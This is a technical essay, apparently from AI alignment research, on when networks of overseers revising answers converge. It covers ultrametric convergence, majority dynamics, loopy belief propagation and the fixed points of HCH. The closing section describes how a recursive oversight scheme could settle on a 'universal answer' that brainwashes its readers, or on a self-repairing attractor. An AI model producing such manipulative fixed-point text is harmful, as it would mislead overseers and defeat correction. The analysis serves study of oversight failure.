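We can also express this as a distance between states. We give the permit a weight of 3, the root 2 and the sponsor 1, and define the distance between two states as the largest weight among the nodes where they differ. If every node starts at yes, simultaneous revision corrects the permit, then the root and then the sponsor, so the distance from the consistent state falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0.

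This distance is an ultrametric, meaning that the distance from x to z is never more than the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. This holds because if x and z differ at a node, y must differ from at least one of them there. All the states within a given distance of the consistent state form a box, so such distances suit irregular schedules. In *Asynchronous iterations in ultrametric spaces*, Gurney (2018) proves that a tree reaches a single consistent state under every totally asynchronous schedule exactly when a suitable ultrametric exists. The ultrametric must have finitely many values. A round of simultaneous revision must never increase the distance between two states, and the distance between successive states must fall until the tree settles.

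The weights above don't quite meet Gurney's conditions. If the permit's displayed answer is yes, two states that differ only at the sponsor, a distance of 1, can lead to states that differ at the root, a distance of 2. But the weights do meet the conditions of Daggitt and colleagues, who require only that the distance between successive states, and between any state and a consistent one, fall with each round unless it is already zero. Distances must be whole numbers with an upper limit, but they needn't be symmetric.

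Daggitt and colleagues also show that the schedule has to behave well only until the tree converges. They divide the schedule into pseudocycles, periods in which the old answers on each overseer's display expire and the overseer then revises. Each pseudocycle moves the tree at least one box further in. The project tree therefore needs only three pseudocycles, after which an overseer can stop work without changing the result.

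Üresin and Dubois also claimed that revision converges to a unique result if F is monotone, never raises an answer and maps a finite set of states into itself. Daggitt and colleagues found a mistake in this claim while translating the theory into Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. Revision settles under these conditions, but not necessarily on the same state every time. Their counterexample amounts to one overseer who never changes the current answer, so the tree keeps whatever answer it starts with.

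A changing tree needs more care. Daggitt and Griffin criticise earlier work for treating each change in the set of participants as a new problem that starts where the last one ended. A message from a participant who has left can still arrive and affect the new problem. Similarly, a parent in an answer tree might drop a sub-question and still receive a reply to it.

### Counting disagreements

Some trees with cycles settle because each change of answer reduces the number of parent-child pairs that disagree. Suppose that overseers revise one at a time, each adopting the majority answer among its neighbours, and that every node has an odd number of neighbours, so there are no ties. An overseer changes its answer only if more than half of its neighbours disagree with it, so the change removes more disagreements than it creates. A tree of n nodes has n − 1 parent-child pairs, so the overseers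 make at most n − 1 changes in total.

When two neighbours revise at the same time, both may switch and still disagree, as in the copying pair. If the answers are yes on even levels and no on odd levels, simultaneous revision reverses every answer in every round.

In a threshold network, each node answers yes if the weighted votes of its neighbours pass a threshold. Goles and Olivos studied these networks extensively. A known result is that if all nodes revise simultaneously and influence is symmetric, so that each node gives a neighbour the same weight as it receives, the network ends in a consistent state or alternates between two states. *An energy function and its application to the periodic behavior of k-reversible processes* (2013) explains that the usual proof relies on an energy function, a quantity that changes in only one direction.

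The proof in *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics* (2023) counts disagreements between each overseer's new answer and the neighbours' answers from the round before. Let xᵢ(t) be the answer at node i after t rounds. The latest count compares xᵢ(t + 1) with xⱼ(t) for all neighbours i and j. Because influence is symmetric, we can write the previous count as a comparison of xᵢ(t − 1) with the same xⱼ(t). Overseer i chose xᵢ(t + 1) to agree with as many of the xⱼ(t) as possible, so the count falls if any overseer's new answer differs from the one two rounds earlier. The count can't fall forever, and when it stops, every answer matches the one two rounds earlier, so the tree has settled or alternates between two states. This takes at most as many rounds as there are pairs of neighbours.

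We can often make the weights in an answer tree symmetric by rescaling them, even though a parent usually relies on its children's answers more than they rely on the parent's. Multiplying all of a node's weights and its threshold by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions, so we can work down from the root and rescale each child until its weight on the parent equals the parent's weight on it. These adjustments don't conflict because a tree has no closed loops, whereas in a general network they might.

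The energy argument then applies to any tree of threshold overseers in which each parent and child either both tend to copy each other or both tend to contradict each other. Their answers always settle if the overseers revise one at a time, see current answers, don't count their own old answers, and keep an answer when the vote is tied. One-way influence doesn't prevent this, because the part of the tree that doesn't depend on the rest settles first. Under these conditions, answers can fail to settle only if the tree contains a pair in which one overseer tends to copy the other and the other tends to contradict it, like the root and B in the liar example.

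Overseers who aren't neighbours can safely revise together, so alternating between even and odd levels also works. In other networks, revising in groups can produce longer cycles than revising one at a time or all at once. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) reports that majority networks revised group by group can have cycles of any length, and that the length can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) therefore defines stability relative to a schedule. A network is stable for a schedule if, whatever its thresholds, it has no cycles of more than one state under that schedule.

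One overseer that follows a different rule need not disrupt the whole tree. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016) lets one node follow any rule while all the others follow thresholds and revise simultaneously. Among the others, only that node's neighbours can keep departing from the two-round pattern, and only when its vote decides theirs.

### Two stable states and an unlucky schedule

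The copying pair failed when both overseers revised at once. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, proved that a very broad class of systems with two or more stable states can fail in this way. The theorem in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) makes the following assumptions:

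- Each node has finitely many possible answers, and its overseer always responds in the same way to the same information.
- The response doesn't depend on the node's own present or past answers.
- The response depends only on the last k states of the tree, for some fixed k, and possibly on the time.
- Any group of overseers may revise at the same step, and everyone sees the new answers immediately.
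- The schedule is fair, meaning that every overseer revises infinitely often.

If such a system can come to rest in two or more different states, then some fair schedule, from some starting point, never settles.

To see why, suppose that responses depend only on the current state. Call a state committed if every fair schedule from it leads to the same final state. Two committed states that differ only at node i must lead to the same final state, because if overseer i revises first, the old answer at i has no effect and the two states become identical. We can move between any two states by changing one answer at a time, so if every state were committed, they would all lead to the same final state. But there are at least two final states, so some state is uncommitted.

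Jaggard and colleagues then show that, from any uncommitted state, we can schedule any chosen overseer to revise and still end in an uncommitted state. Choosing each overseer in turn gives a fair schedule under which the tree never commits. They also prove that a system that always settles must commit at some point, so this system can't always settle. For the copying pair, the uncommitted states are (yes, no) and (no, yes), and simultaneous revision alternates between them.

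Under these assumptions, a tree that settles under every fair schedule has exactly one consistent state. The converse is false, because the tree with children A and B has exactly one consistent state but does not settle under every fair schedule. Jaggard and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computation, no efficient general test can determine whether a system always settles.

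The same problem can occur even if two overseers never submit revisions at once, because one may be working from an old display. If both members of the copying pair start work when the display shows (yes, no), they will swap answers even if one submits ten minutes before the other. When each revision takes 15 minutes, the organiser would have to lock neighbouring workspaces while someone is working on one of them.

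Workers in a persistent workspace see the old answer, so the theorem may not cover them. Suppose each overseer answers yes if its old answer or its neighbour's answer is yes. The pair still has two consistent states, but it now settles under every fair schedule, because an answer can change only from no to yes. But nobody can withdraw a mistaken yes. Unlimited memory can also help. In one of Jaggard and colleagues' examples, one node copies the other. The other node answers yes if it has ever seen the copier change from no to yes, and no otherwise. This system has two stable states and always settles.

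Limiting the delays between revisions can also help. In an example by Jaggard and colleagues, n overseers all see one another, and each reports a concern if anyone else does. The answers are stable when everyone reports a concern or no one does. A single concern can circulate forever if only the overseer reporting it and the next in line revise at each step. The first sees no other concern and withdraws theirs, while the second sees the first's concern and reports one too. If two overseers ever report a concern at once, it spreads to everyone. With ten overseers, the tree always settles if each revises at least once in every eight steps, but it may not settle if the limit is nine.

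The theorem doesn't establish how likely failure is. If each member of the copying pair revises with probability one half at each step, independently of the other, the pair has an even chance of settling at each step. After ten steps, the chance that they still disagree is less than one in a thousand. But randomness doesn't always help. Jaggard and colleagues construct a system of n nodes, each with three possible answers, that can reach a stable state from only 4n + 2 of its 3ⁿ starting states. For ten nodes, that is 42 out of 59,049.

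### When two texts are the same answer

All these results require a rule for when two answers are equal. Daggitt and colleagues allow any "suitable notion of equality" at each node, so paraphrases may count as equal. But the rule must be transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

Equality based on word overlap isn't transitive. Suppose two ten-word answers count as equal if they share at least eight words. An overseer who replaces one word at each visit never makes a neighbouring answer stale, but after ten visits none of the original words may remain. The answer could have changed from approval to rejection without anyone revising the answers that depend on it.

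An ultrametric avoids this. If A and B are at most r apart, and so are B and C, then A and C are too, so any cut-off gives a transitive rule. Gurney gives an ultrametric for strings of characters that depends on the first position where they differ. It would be a poor guide to meaning, because "Yes, it is safe" and "It is safe, yes" differ at the first letter. A better distance for an answer tree would compare the parts of an answer in order of importance, just as the permit came before the root and the sponsor in the project tree. Two answers could be 3 apart if their verdicts differ, 2 if the verdicts match but the figures differ, and 1 if only the wording differs. Treating answers 1 apart as equal would then ignore rewording but not a change of verdict or figures.

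This rule works only if the overseers' verdicts and figures don't depend on how their neighbours word their answers. We can then study the verdicts and figures as a separate tree, which may converge even while the wording keeps changing. If a neighbour's paraphrase can reverse an overseer's verdict, the rule would hide a change that matters.

Without such a rule, wording alone can keep a tree stale, even when the overseers are perfectly predictable. Suppose the parent's overseer quotes the child's phrase exactly, while the child's overseer has instructions not to repeat the parent's phrasing. If the only phrases in use are "about 40" and "roughly 40", the wording has no consistent state, just like the copy-and-contradict pair, although both overseers agree on 40 throughout.

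Random rewording can have a similar effect. Suppose the substance of the answers has settled, each node has at most three neighbours, and each revision changes the wording with probability p. A revision clears one stale marker and adds at most 3p new ones on average. If p is below one third, the expected number of revisions is at most the initial number of stale nodes divided by 1 − 3p. For 40 stale nodes and p = 0.2, that is at most 100 revisions. With p = 0.5 there is no such bound, and a large tree could stay stale for a very long time. If a rule for deciding when two answers are equal cut the probability of a change that counts from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected number of revisions for the same 40 nodes would be at most about 47.

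## What happens when overseers exchange degrees of belief?

When questions have yes-or-no answers, overseers can exchange probabilities instead of verdicts. On a tree, they can reach exactly the right probabilities, provided that no overseer sends a neighbour's own evidence back to that neighbour. If they break this rule, they count the same evidence repeatedly, even when there are only two of them. When the questions form loops, evidence can return to its source even if every overseer follows the rule. Revision may then settle on overconfident answers, have several fixed points, or oscillate forever.

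### Belief propagation

Suppose that two neighbouring questions tend to have the same answer, and let a be how many times as likely they are to agree as to disagree before anyone looks at the evidence. Overseer i first sets aside everything heard from overseer j. The remaining evidence gives odds of r to 1 that the answer at i is yes. To work out what this implies for j, we give a yes at i the weight r and a no the weight 1, and multiply the weight by a when the two answers agree. A yes at j then has a total weight of ar + 1, and a no has r + a. Overseer i therefore sends j the odds

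(ar + 1)/(r + a).

In belief propagation, every overseer sends such a message to each neighbour in every round. The odds r combine the overseer's own evidence with the latest messages from all neighbours except the recipient. To find the probability of yes at a node, its overseer multiplies the odds from the node's own evidence by the messages from all its neighbours.

Take three questions in a row, A, B and C, with a = 3 on both links. Only overseer A has evidence, with odds of 9 to 1 for yes. A sends B odds of 28/12, or 2.33, which is a probability of 70%. B sends C odds of 1.5, or 60%. The messages in the other direction have odds of 1 to 1, so they change nothing. The final probabilities of yes are 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C. Each link halves the gap between the probabilities of yes and no, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2.

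These probabilities are correct, as they always are when belief propagation runs on a tree. Removing node i splits the tree into separate branches, and each message to i summarizes the evidence in one branch. If the overseers' evidence comes from separate sources, the branches are independent once the answer at i is fixed, so multiplying their odds combines the evidence correctly.

The messages also settle, although information flows both up and down. A message from node i to node j depends only on messages from farther away from j, so no message depends on itself. The proof from the leaves up therefore applies, with messages in place of nodes. Tatikonda and Jordan (2013) state in *Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures* that the messages settle from any starting values. If all nodes send at once, this takes as many rounds as the longest path has links, according to Murphy, Weiss and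 Jordan (2013, first published in 1999) in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*. One sweep from the leaves to the root and another back is also enough, as Yates, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs*. A tree of n questions then needs 2(n − 1) messages.

### Counting the same evidence twice

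In the answer trees of the earlier sections, each overseer saw a neighbour's whole answer. If A, B and C do the same, A sees B's figure of 70%. That figure rests entirely on A's own evidence, but A treats it as new information and raises the odds from 9 to 13.5. B then sees that A has become more confident and becomes more confident too. The three settle at 94%, 77% and 64%, although nobody has found any new evidence.

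The error is easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence then adds up. Suppose that two overseers each have evidence worth 1, and each adds a fraction w of the other's whole belief:

b₁ = 1 + wb₂, b₂ = 1 + wb₁.

With w = 0.5, the right answer is 1.5, the overseer's own evidence plus half of the neighbour's. The overseers reach it after one exchange. Every later exchange makes their answers worse, moving them to 1.75, then 1.875, and eventually to 2. As probabilities, their final answer is 88% and the right answer is 82%. Adding a fixed fraction is an approximation that works best for weak evidence. The exact formula with a = 3 gives 1.47 as the right answer and 1.73 as the result of reading whole beliefs.

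With w = 1, both overseers are answering the same question, and the correct log-odds are 2. But each overseer's log-odds grow by 1 every round without limit. After ten rounds they reach 11, or about 60,000 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 7 to 1.

For w below 1, this revision is a contraction, so the overseers settle on a single consistent state. But the log-odds in that state are 1/(1 − w²) times the correct value, or 4/3 times for w = 0.5. The overseers can avoid this error by writing a separate answer for each neighbour, or by subtracting a neighbour's last message before replying to that neighbour. Both methods are easy with numbers, but an overseer can't subtract a paragraph of text and would need a record of which evidence each answer rests on.

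### When two branches share a sub-question

A shared lemma can create a loop. Suppose the root has two children, A and B, which both depend on the same lemma. The lemma's evidence reaches the root through both A and B. It also travels from the lemma through A, the root and B, then back to the lemma as if it were new. Leaving out the recipient's last message doesn't prevent this, because the evidence comes back through a different neighbour.

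The damage depends on how strong the links are. In the table, only the lemma has evidence, with odds of 9 to 1, and all four links have the same strength. The first column gives the probability that two linked answers agree when we consider that link alone.

| Agreement on each link | Lemma, correct | Lemma, belief propagation | Root, correct | Root, belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 91.7% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
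| 95% | 90% | 99.4% | 89.1% | 98.3% |

Messages on this graph converge to the same values from any starting point, and the results are at least on the right side of 50%. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both properties hold for the nodes of any single loop of yes-or-no questions, unless some link is completely certain. Faster convergence also goes with smaller approximation errors. Here, after going once round the loop, a message keeps at most 6% of its strength with the weaker links and at most 66% with the stronger ones.

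Giving each branch its own copy of the lemma removes the loop, but if both copies rest on the same experiment, that experiment is still counted twice. With 95% links, the root would reach 95.6%, well above the correct 89.1%. The guarantee for trees applies only if different nodes have different evidence.

Tatikonda and Jordan describe exactly what belief propagation computes on a graph with loops. From any starting question, the paths of n steps that never go straight back along the link just used form a tree in which the same question can appear many times. After n rounds, belief propagation gives the correct answer for this unwrapped tree, which treats each copy of a question as a separate question with its own evidence. For four questions that all link to one another, the tree has 3,070 nodes after ten rounds.

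### How strong the links may be

Mooij and Kappen write the update in a form that makes its sensitivity easier to see. Let J be half the logarithm of a, so that J is positive if linked answers tend to agree (a reinforcing link) and negative if they tend to differ (a repelling link). Let θᵢ be half the log-odds of overseer i's own evidence, and m(i→j) half the log-odds of the message from i to j. Then

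tanh m(i→j) = tanh J · tanh(θᵢ + Σ m(k→i)),

where the sum runs over all neighbours k of i except j. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns half the log-odds into the lean. A link therefore passes on a fixed fraction of the lean, tanh J, as in the row of three questions, where the fraction was one half.

A small change in one incoming message changes an outgoing message by at most tanh|J| times as much. If a node has d neighbours, each of its outgoing messages depends on d − 1 incoming ones. Belief propagation is therefore a contraction if, at every node,

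(d − 1) tanh|J| < 1,

where J is the node's strongest link. It then converges to a unique fixed point from any starting messages. The unwrapped tree gives the same picture: each step away from the root multiplies the number of copies by d − 1, while each link weakens their influence to at most tanh|J| of what it was.

With two neighbours per node, as in a single loop, the condition holds for any link strength short of certainty. With three neighbours, linked answers may agree up to 75% of the time, with six up to 60%, and with eleven up to 55%. Mooij and Kappen also give a less strict condition, which requires the sum of tanh|J| over all of a node's links except the weakest to be below 1. If a node has three links with tanh|J| values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, this sum is 0.9, so the condition holds. The simpler condition gives 1.4 and fails.

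Their best condition of this kind requires the influence matrix between messages to have a spectral radius below 1. On a tree the spectral radius is zero, so the condition guarantees convergence however strong the links are. In a shorter version of the work, *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation*, Mooij and Kappen (2012) report that their conditions seem to be sharp when all the links are reinforcing or all are repelling.

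### Four questions with no evidence

An example with four questions, each linked to the other three, shows what can happen beyond the limit. Every link has J = 1, which means that two linked answers would agree 88% of the time if theirs were the only link. No overseer has any evidence. Swapping yes and no for every question changes nothing, so the correct probability of yes is 50% for each.

Suppose that all messages are equal, and let u be their lean. Each outgoing message combines two incoming ones, which turns the update into

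u ← 2u tanh J/(1 + u²).

One fixed point is u = 0, which gives the correct 50%. Any other fixed point must satisfy u² = 2 tanh J − 1, which is possible only if tanh J is above one half. Mooij and Kappen's condition for three neighbours stops holding at the same threshold. For J = 1 we get u = ±0.723, and combining three such messages gives a probability of 99.6% or 0.4%.

Near 50%, each round multiplies a probability's distance from 50% by 1.52, so small imbalances grow. If every message starts at 50.5%, each node's probability starts at 51.5%, reaches 62% after five rounds and 96.8% after ten, and then settles at 99.6%. Near either extreme fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from that point by about 0.31. The overseers therefore become almost certain, and their starting beliefs alone determine in which direction.

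A small amount of evidence does not remove the problem. Suppose each overseer has separate evidence that gives a 60% probability of yes. The correct probability is now 83%, because the four pieces of evidence support one another. Belief propagation settles at 99.8% if the messages start at 50%. If the overseers start from firm noes, it settles at about 1%, because they keep reinforcing one another's noes despite their evidence for yes.

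Repelling links produce oscillation instead. With J = −1 and no evidence, the four questions cannot all have different answers, which physicists call frustration. The correct probability is still 50%. If all the messages start slightly above 50%, they cross 50% in every round and land farther from it each time, until all four probabilities alternate between 99.6% and 0.4%.

Knoll, Mehta and colleagues (2016), in *Fixed Points of Belief Propagation*, found all the fixed points of this four-question graph. Ordinary belief propagation can find only the fixed points it converges to, so they rewrote the update as polynomial equations. They started from equations with known solutions, gradually changed these into the belief propagation equations, and tracked each solution as the equations changed. With strong repelling links, they found a single fixed point that belief propagation failed to reach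 in 400,000 rounds. This disproved a conjecture that belief propagation always converges when its fixed point is unique.

That fixed point was also accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.004 across the region where belief propagation didn't converge, compared with 0.304 for the values belief propagation produced. Damping can often make belief propagation reach such a point. As with the swinging and runaway cost trees, damping can make 50% stable in the example with J = −1 but not in the one with J = 1. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) found that, on the uniform graphs it studied, damping can likewise stabilise a unique fixed point but not an unstable one that lies between two stable ones.

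Repelling links behave like reinforcing ones if we can divide the questions into two groups so that every link joins one group to the other, because swapping yes and no throughout one group makes every link reinforcing. A tree always divides this way, into its odd and even levels, and so does the loop with the shared lemma. The four mutually linked questions can't be divided this way because they contain triangles.

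Grids that mix reinforcing and repelling links may rarely have more than one fixed point. Knoll and colleagues also tested 100 grids of nine questions each, drawing the links (J) and evidence (θ) at random between −3 and 3. Every grid had exactly one fixed point, and belief propagation converged on 99 of the 100 grids.

### Which graphs can have several fixed points?

The conditions so far limit the strength of the links. Watanabe, in *Uniqueness of Belief Propagation on Signed Graphs*, asked which graphs have a unique fixed point however strong their links are. This depends only on the graph's shape and on which links are reinforcing and which are repelling. If all links are reinforcing, the fixed point is unique for every strength and all evidence exactly when each connected part of the graph is a tree or contains a single loop.

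An answer tree with one shared lemma meets this condition, so it is guaranteed a unique answer. If one extra link lets the root consult the lemma directly, the graph has two independent loops, and its fixed points depend on the strength of the links. With no evidence and reinforcing links that agree less than about 83% of the time, Mooij and Kappen's spectral-radius condition still guarantees that 50% is the only fixed point. When the links agree 95% of the time, the root has stable fixed points near 99.9% and 0.1%, so its belief can settle at almost complete certainty in either answer without evidence.

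Repelling links can restore uniqueness. *Graph Zeta Function in the Bethe Free Energy and Loopy Belief Propagation* (2010) proves that a connected graph with two loops has a unique fixed point if swapping yes and no at any choice of nodes always leaves at least one repelling link. It also shows that the number of fixed points is odd, leaving aside borderline cases in which several merge into one.

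Two papers from late 2026 count the fixed points more generally. A solution to the polynomial equations for a fixed point represents beliefs only if all its odds are positive, but the equations also have solutions with negative or complex odds, which overseers could never reach. Watanabe (2026), in *Counting the Fixed Points of Binary Belief Propagation*, gives an exact formula for the total number of solutions, which holds for all but exceptional values of the links and evidence. The formula adds up a weight for every set of links in which no node has exactly one link. A set's weight is the product, over the nodes it touches, of the node's number of links in the set minus one.

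For the four-question graph, the sum has five parts:

- The empty set counts 1.
- The four triangles count 1 each.
- The three loops through all four questions count 1 each.
- The six sets that leave out one link count 4 each, because two nodes have three links and the other two have two.
- The full set of six links counts 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

There are 1 + 4 + 3 + 24 + 16 = 48 solutions in total. At least 8 of them are real regardless of the evidence, as long as no link has zero strength.

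Watanabe also proves that exactly one positive fixed point remains if the evidence at every node is strong enough. This holds for links of any finite strength, even when the evidence favours yes at some nodes and no at others. On the four-question graph with J = 1 and equal evidence everywhere, a formula that Knoll and colleagues use gives a threshold of about 66% for yes. The second stable fixed point disappears when each overseer's own evidence reaches that level, so the 60% in the earlier example was slightly too weak.

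Strong evidence also helps to prove convergence. The tanh curve is flat far from zero, so an overseer who is already confident barely reacts to a small change in a message. Mooij and Kappen use this to tighten their condition. In the same example, applying the tightened condition once proves convergence only if the overseers' own evidence is at least about 99.7%, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible messages. Each further application narrows the range of messages that can still occur, and enough of them prove convergence for any evidence above the 66% threshold.

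Watanabe (2026), in *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points*, proves that the number of fixed points is finite for every finite choice of links and evidence, including the exceptional values that the counting formula leaves out. The beliefs therefore can't drift along a continuous line of fixed points, as they can when overseers average their estimates without an anchor. For the four-question graph, the same paper proves that there are at most 41 positive fixed points. With equal links and equal evidence, Knoll and colleagues never found more than three. The main theorems of both 2026 papers have computer-checked proofs.

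The finiteness paper also describes how the fixed points move as evidence for yes grows at every node. If the links are reinforcing, the fixed points are guaranteed to form one unbroken curve if and only if the graph doesn't contain two parts that share no nodes and each have at least two loops. The four-question graph is too small to contain two such parts. Its curve can still fold back, which makes the overseers' answers depend on the past. If the overseers start convinced of no and the evidence for yes slowly increases, their beliefs stay below 4% until the evidence at each node reaches about 66%, then jump to 99.8%. If the evidence later weakens, the overseers don't return to no at the same point.

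### The Bethe free energy

Another way to understand the fixed points is to find a quantity for which they are the flat points, as physicists do with energy. The Bethe free energy is a function of the probabilities bᵢ at the nodes and of the joint probabilities bᵢⱼ on the links. The joint probabilities must agree with those at the nodes. With dᵢ for the number of neighbours of node i, the function is

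F = −U − [Σ H(bᵢⱼ) − Σ (dᵢ − 1) H(bᵢ)].

U measures how well the beliefs fit the links and the evidence. Each link contributes J times the difference between the probability of agreement and the probability of disagreement, and each node contributes θᵢ times its lean. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A low value of F combines a good fit with as much remaining uncertainty as possible. A node with dᵢ neighbours appears in the entropy of dᵢ links, so the term with dᵢ − 1 corrects for double counting. This correction is exact on a tree but only approximate on a graph with loops.

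The fixed points of belief propagation are the points where F is flat, a result that Watanabe credits to Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss. If the graph has at most one loop, F has a single valley. Watanabe and Fukumizu (2011) prove in *Loopy Belief Propagation, Bethe Free Energy and Graph Zeta Function* that F curves upwards in every direction at all possible beliefs only if the graph has at most one loop. With more loops, F can have several valleys, but it may still have only one.

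Heskes (2002), in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation Are Local Minima*, proved that every stable fixed point is a local minimum of F, but that a local minimum need not be stable. The four-question graph shows both. With J = 1, F is about −5.38 at 50% and −6.01 at the two extremes, so belief propagation moves away from the correct answer towards lower values of F. With J = −1, the only local minimum is at 50%, and belief propagation keeps jumping from one side of 50% to the other.

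Software can avoid the jumps by moving downhill on F directly. *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks* (2013) presents a method that does this and always reaches a local minimum. In the paper's experiments, the two methods usually found the same answer when ordinary belief propagation converged. The downhill method would therefore settle the repelling questions at 50%, but it wouldn't prevent four overseers with reinforcing links from becoming almost certain without evidence.

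F can also help there in another way, by providing a weight for each fixed point. Knoll and colleagues combined the stable fixed points in proportion to e raised to the power −F. In the example where each overseer's evidence gave 60%, the fixed point at 99.8% gets about five times the weight of the one at 1%. The weighted average is 83.3%, within 0.1 percentage points of the correct answer. Across all settings of the four-question graph that had several fixed points, this method reduced the mean squared error from 0.034 to 0.00000002. But it requires finding every stable fixed point first, which took about six seconds for four questions, compared with 0.03 seconds for belief propagation. An organiser of an answer tree could at least restart the revisions from different answers and check whether they always reach the same result.

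### The 1999 experiments

Judea Pearl, who developed belief propagation for networks without loops, warned that with loops "messages may circulate indefinitely". But by the late 1990s, engineers had found that turbo codes, a very successful error-correcting method, amounted to belief propagation on a graph with loops. Murphy and colleagues tested whether belief propagation would also work on graphs with loops outside error correction. They ran it on four networks, updating all nodes at once, and compared the results with exact probabilities. They counted a run as converged when no belief changed by more than 0.0001 in a round.

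| Network | What it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Layers, as in image analysis, with random probabilities | Always converged, in 10.2 rounds on average |
| toyQMR | Small random networks of diseases and symptoms | Always converged, in 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM | Monitoring of patients in intensive care | Always converged, in 14.55 rounds on average |
| QMR-DT | About 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Failed to converge in all four cases |

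On the three networks that converged, the beliefs were close to the correct probabilities. On QMR-DT, nearly every belief jumped between two very different values, and the correct probability didn't always lie between them. The four QMR-DT cases had fewer than 20 positive findings each, which made exact calculation possible.

The oscillation in QMR-DT depended on its priors rather than its size. Diseases in QMR-DT have prior probabilities of around one in a thousand, whereas toyQMR had used random priors between 0 and 1. When Murphy and colleagues made the priors in toyQMR small, it oscillated too. When they gave QMR-DT random priors from the same range as toyQMR's original ones, all four cases converged to accurate beliefs. Weak connections between diseases and symptoms could also cause oscillation. The researchers tested PYRAMID with findings that were very unlikely under the model, because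 they suspected that such findings caused the oscillation. It still converged in 98 of 100 cases at the usual threshold and in all 100 at a looser one.

They left the cause open. One plausible mechanism resembles the four questions with repelling links. A symptom needs only one explanation, so evidence for one disease reduces the need for another. If all the possible diseases look unlikely, each seems necessary to explain the symptom, so all their probabilities rise together. In the next round, each symptom appears to have plenty of explanations, so the probabilities all fall again.

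Simple repairs worked badly. The average of the two values was usually far from the correct probability, though it would be exactly right in the symmetric four-question example. Damping with a weight of 0.1 on the previous messages made three of the four cases converge at the looser threshold of 0.001, usually within 10 to 15 rounds. But several of the resulting beliefs were still quite inaccurate.

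Murphy and colleagues concluded that belief propagation gives a surprisingly good approximation when it converges, so convergence might show whether the method suits a problem. Their evidence supports this for the networks they tested, but the four-question graph is an exception. With reinforcing links, belief propagation converges without damping to 99.6%, although the correct answer is 50%. With repelling links, it oscillates without damping but reaches the correct answer with it.

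## Why can a settled tree still be wrong?

A settled tree can be wrong because overseers can have bad reasons for leaving an answer alone. Loops are one cause, as when four overseers with no evidence became almost certain. But a false answer can also survive when everyone in the tree is careful and no one counts evidence twice.

### The universal answer

In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it pointed out that HCH can have more than one solution and that some may be strange. HCH could return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its readers into repeating it as their own answer. In a milder version, every copy of Hugh believes that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Cousin_it also asked whether an approximation of HCH, which is all that anyone could build, would lead to the right fixed point.

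Call such a text u, and suppose that Hugh always asks the machine something before he replies. If the machine answers u to every question, Hugh reads u and replies u, so the machine's answer is what a perfect imitation of him would output. The machine therefore satisfies the definition for every question, although no copy of Hugh ever thought of u.

If Hugh answers some questions alone, the universal answer u can't be the answer to every question. HCH is still unique for well-founded questions, which are those whose chains of sub-questions all end. With any other question, Hugh eventually asks the machine something that has an endless chain, the machine replies u, and he repeats it. So u can be the answer to all the questions that aren't well-founded, but only those.

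Christiano replied that ruling out a bad solution takes work. A scene in the web novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* shows how an attempt to do so can fail. Harry can send a piece of paper back in time, and he wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read the paper that arrives from the future and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will copy the numbers and send them back. Otherwise, he will send back the next pair on his list. The only consistent result should be that he receives and sends back the right factors, 397 and 457. But the paper that arrives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and Harry is so frightened that he copies the message and sends it back. The message was a fixed point of his actual behaviour, though not of his plan. Similarly, F describes what overseers would actually do, which may differ from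 what they intend or are told to do.

### HCH as a lookup table

We can write HCH as a revision map by giving every possible question its own node. The questions are all plain texts shorter than 10 kilobytes, of which there are more than 10²¹⁰⁰⁰. A lookup table T lists one reply to each. Hugh answers each question in turn, looking up as many replies in T as he likes, and his answers form the next table, F(T). A table satisfies the definition of HCH exactly when F(T) = T.

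The result of repeated revision can depend on the first table. If every entry starts as "I don't know", the next table contains the answers Hugh gives without useful help. The one after that contains the answers he gives when he can consult those, and so on. After k rounds, the table contains the answers of a tree with k levels, so u appears only if some copy of Hugh thinks of it. But if the first table contains u everywhere and Hugh always consults it, u stays there. A method that looks for any table with F(T) = T could find either solution.

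Revising the tables can also end in a cycle, as it does if Hugh always contradicts the machine. One suggested fix is to let him consult a random mixture of several earlier tables. Suppose he looks up a yes-or-no question in one of the last two tables, chosen at random, and contradicts the answer he finds. If the answer is no in the first table and yes in the second, the probability of yes in the next four tables is 50%, 25%, 62.5% and 56.25%, and it converges to 50%. The probabilities settle, but Hugh's individual answers still vary at random and give no information about the question.

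### Habits that repair themselves

Critics of HCH have argued that attractors are a likelier danger than brainwashing texts. An attractor is a set of texts such that an overseer who reads one tends to write another from the set. For example, people who read very sad text might write very sad text. The largest attractors should be self-repairing, meaning that an overseer who reads a slightly unusual version writes one closer to the pattern. A text that works like a precise sequence of hypnotic flashing lights lacks this property, because a small change would probably ruin its effect. Durable attractors are therefore more likely to resemble exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. A way of framing a problem may lead readers to frame it the same way, and an argument for working on something else may convince each reader in turn. An overseer might also be unable to resist passing on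 a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory.

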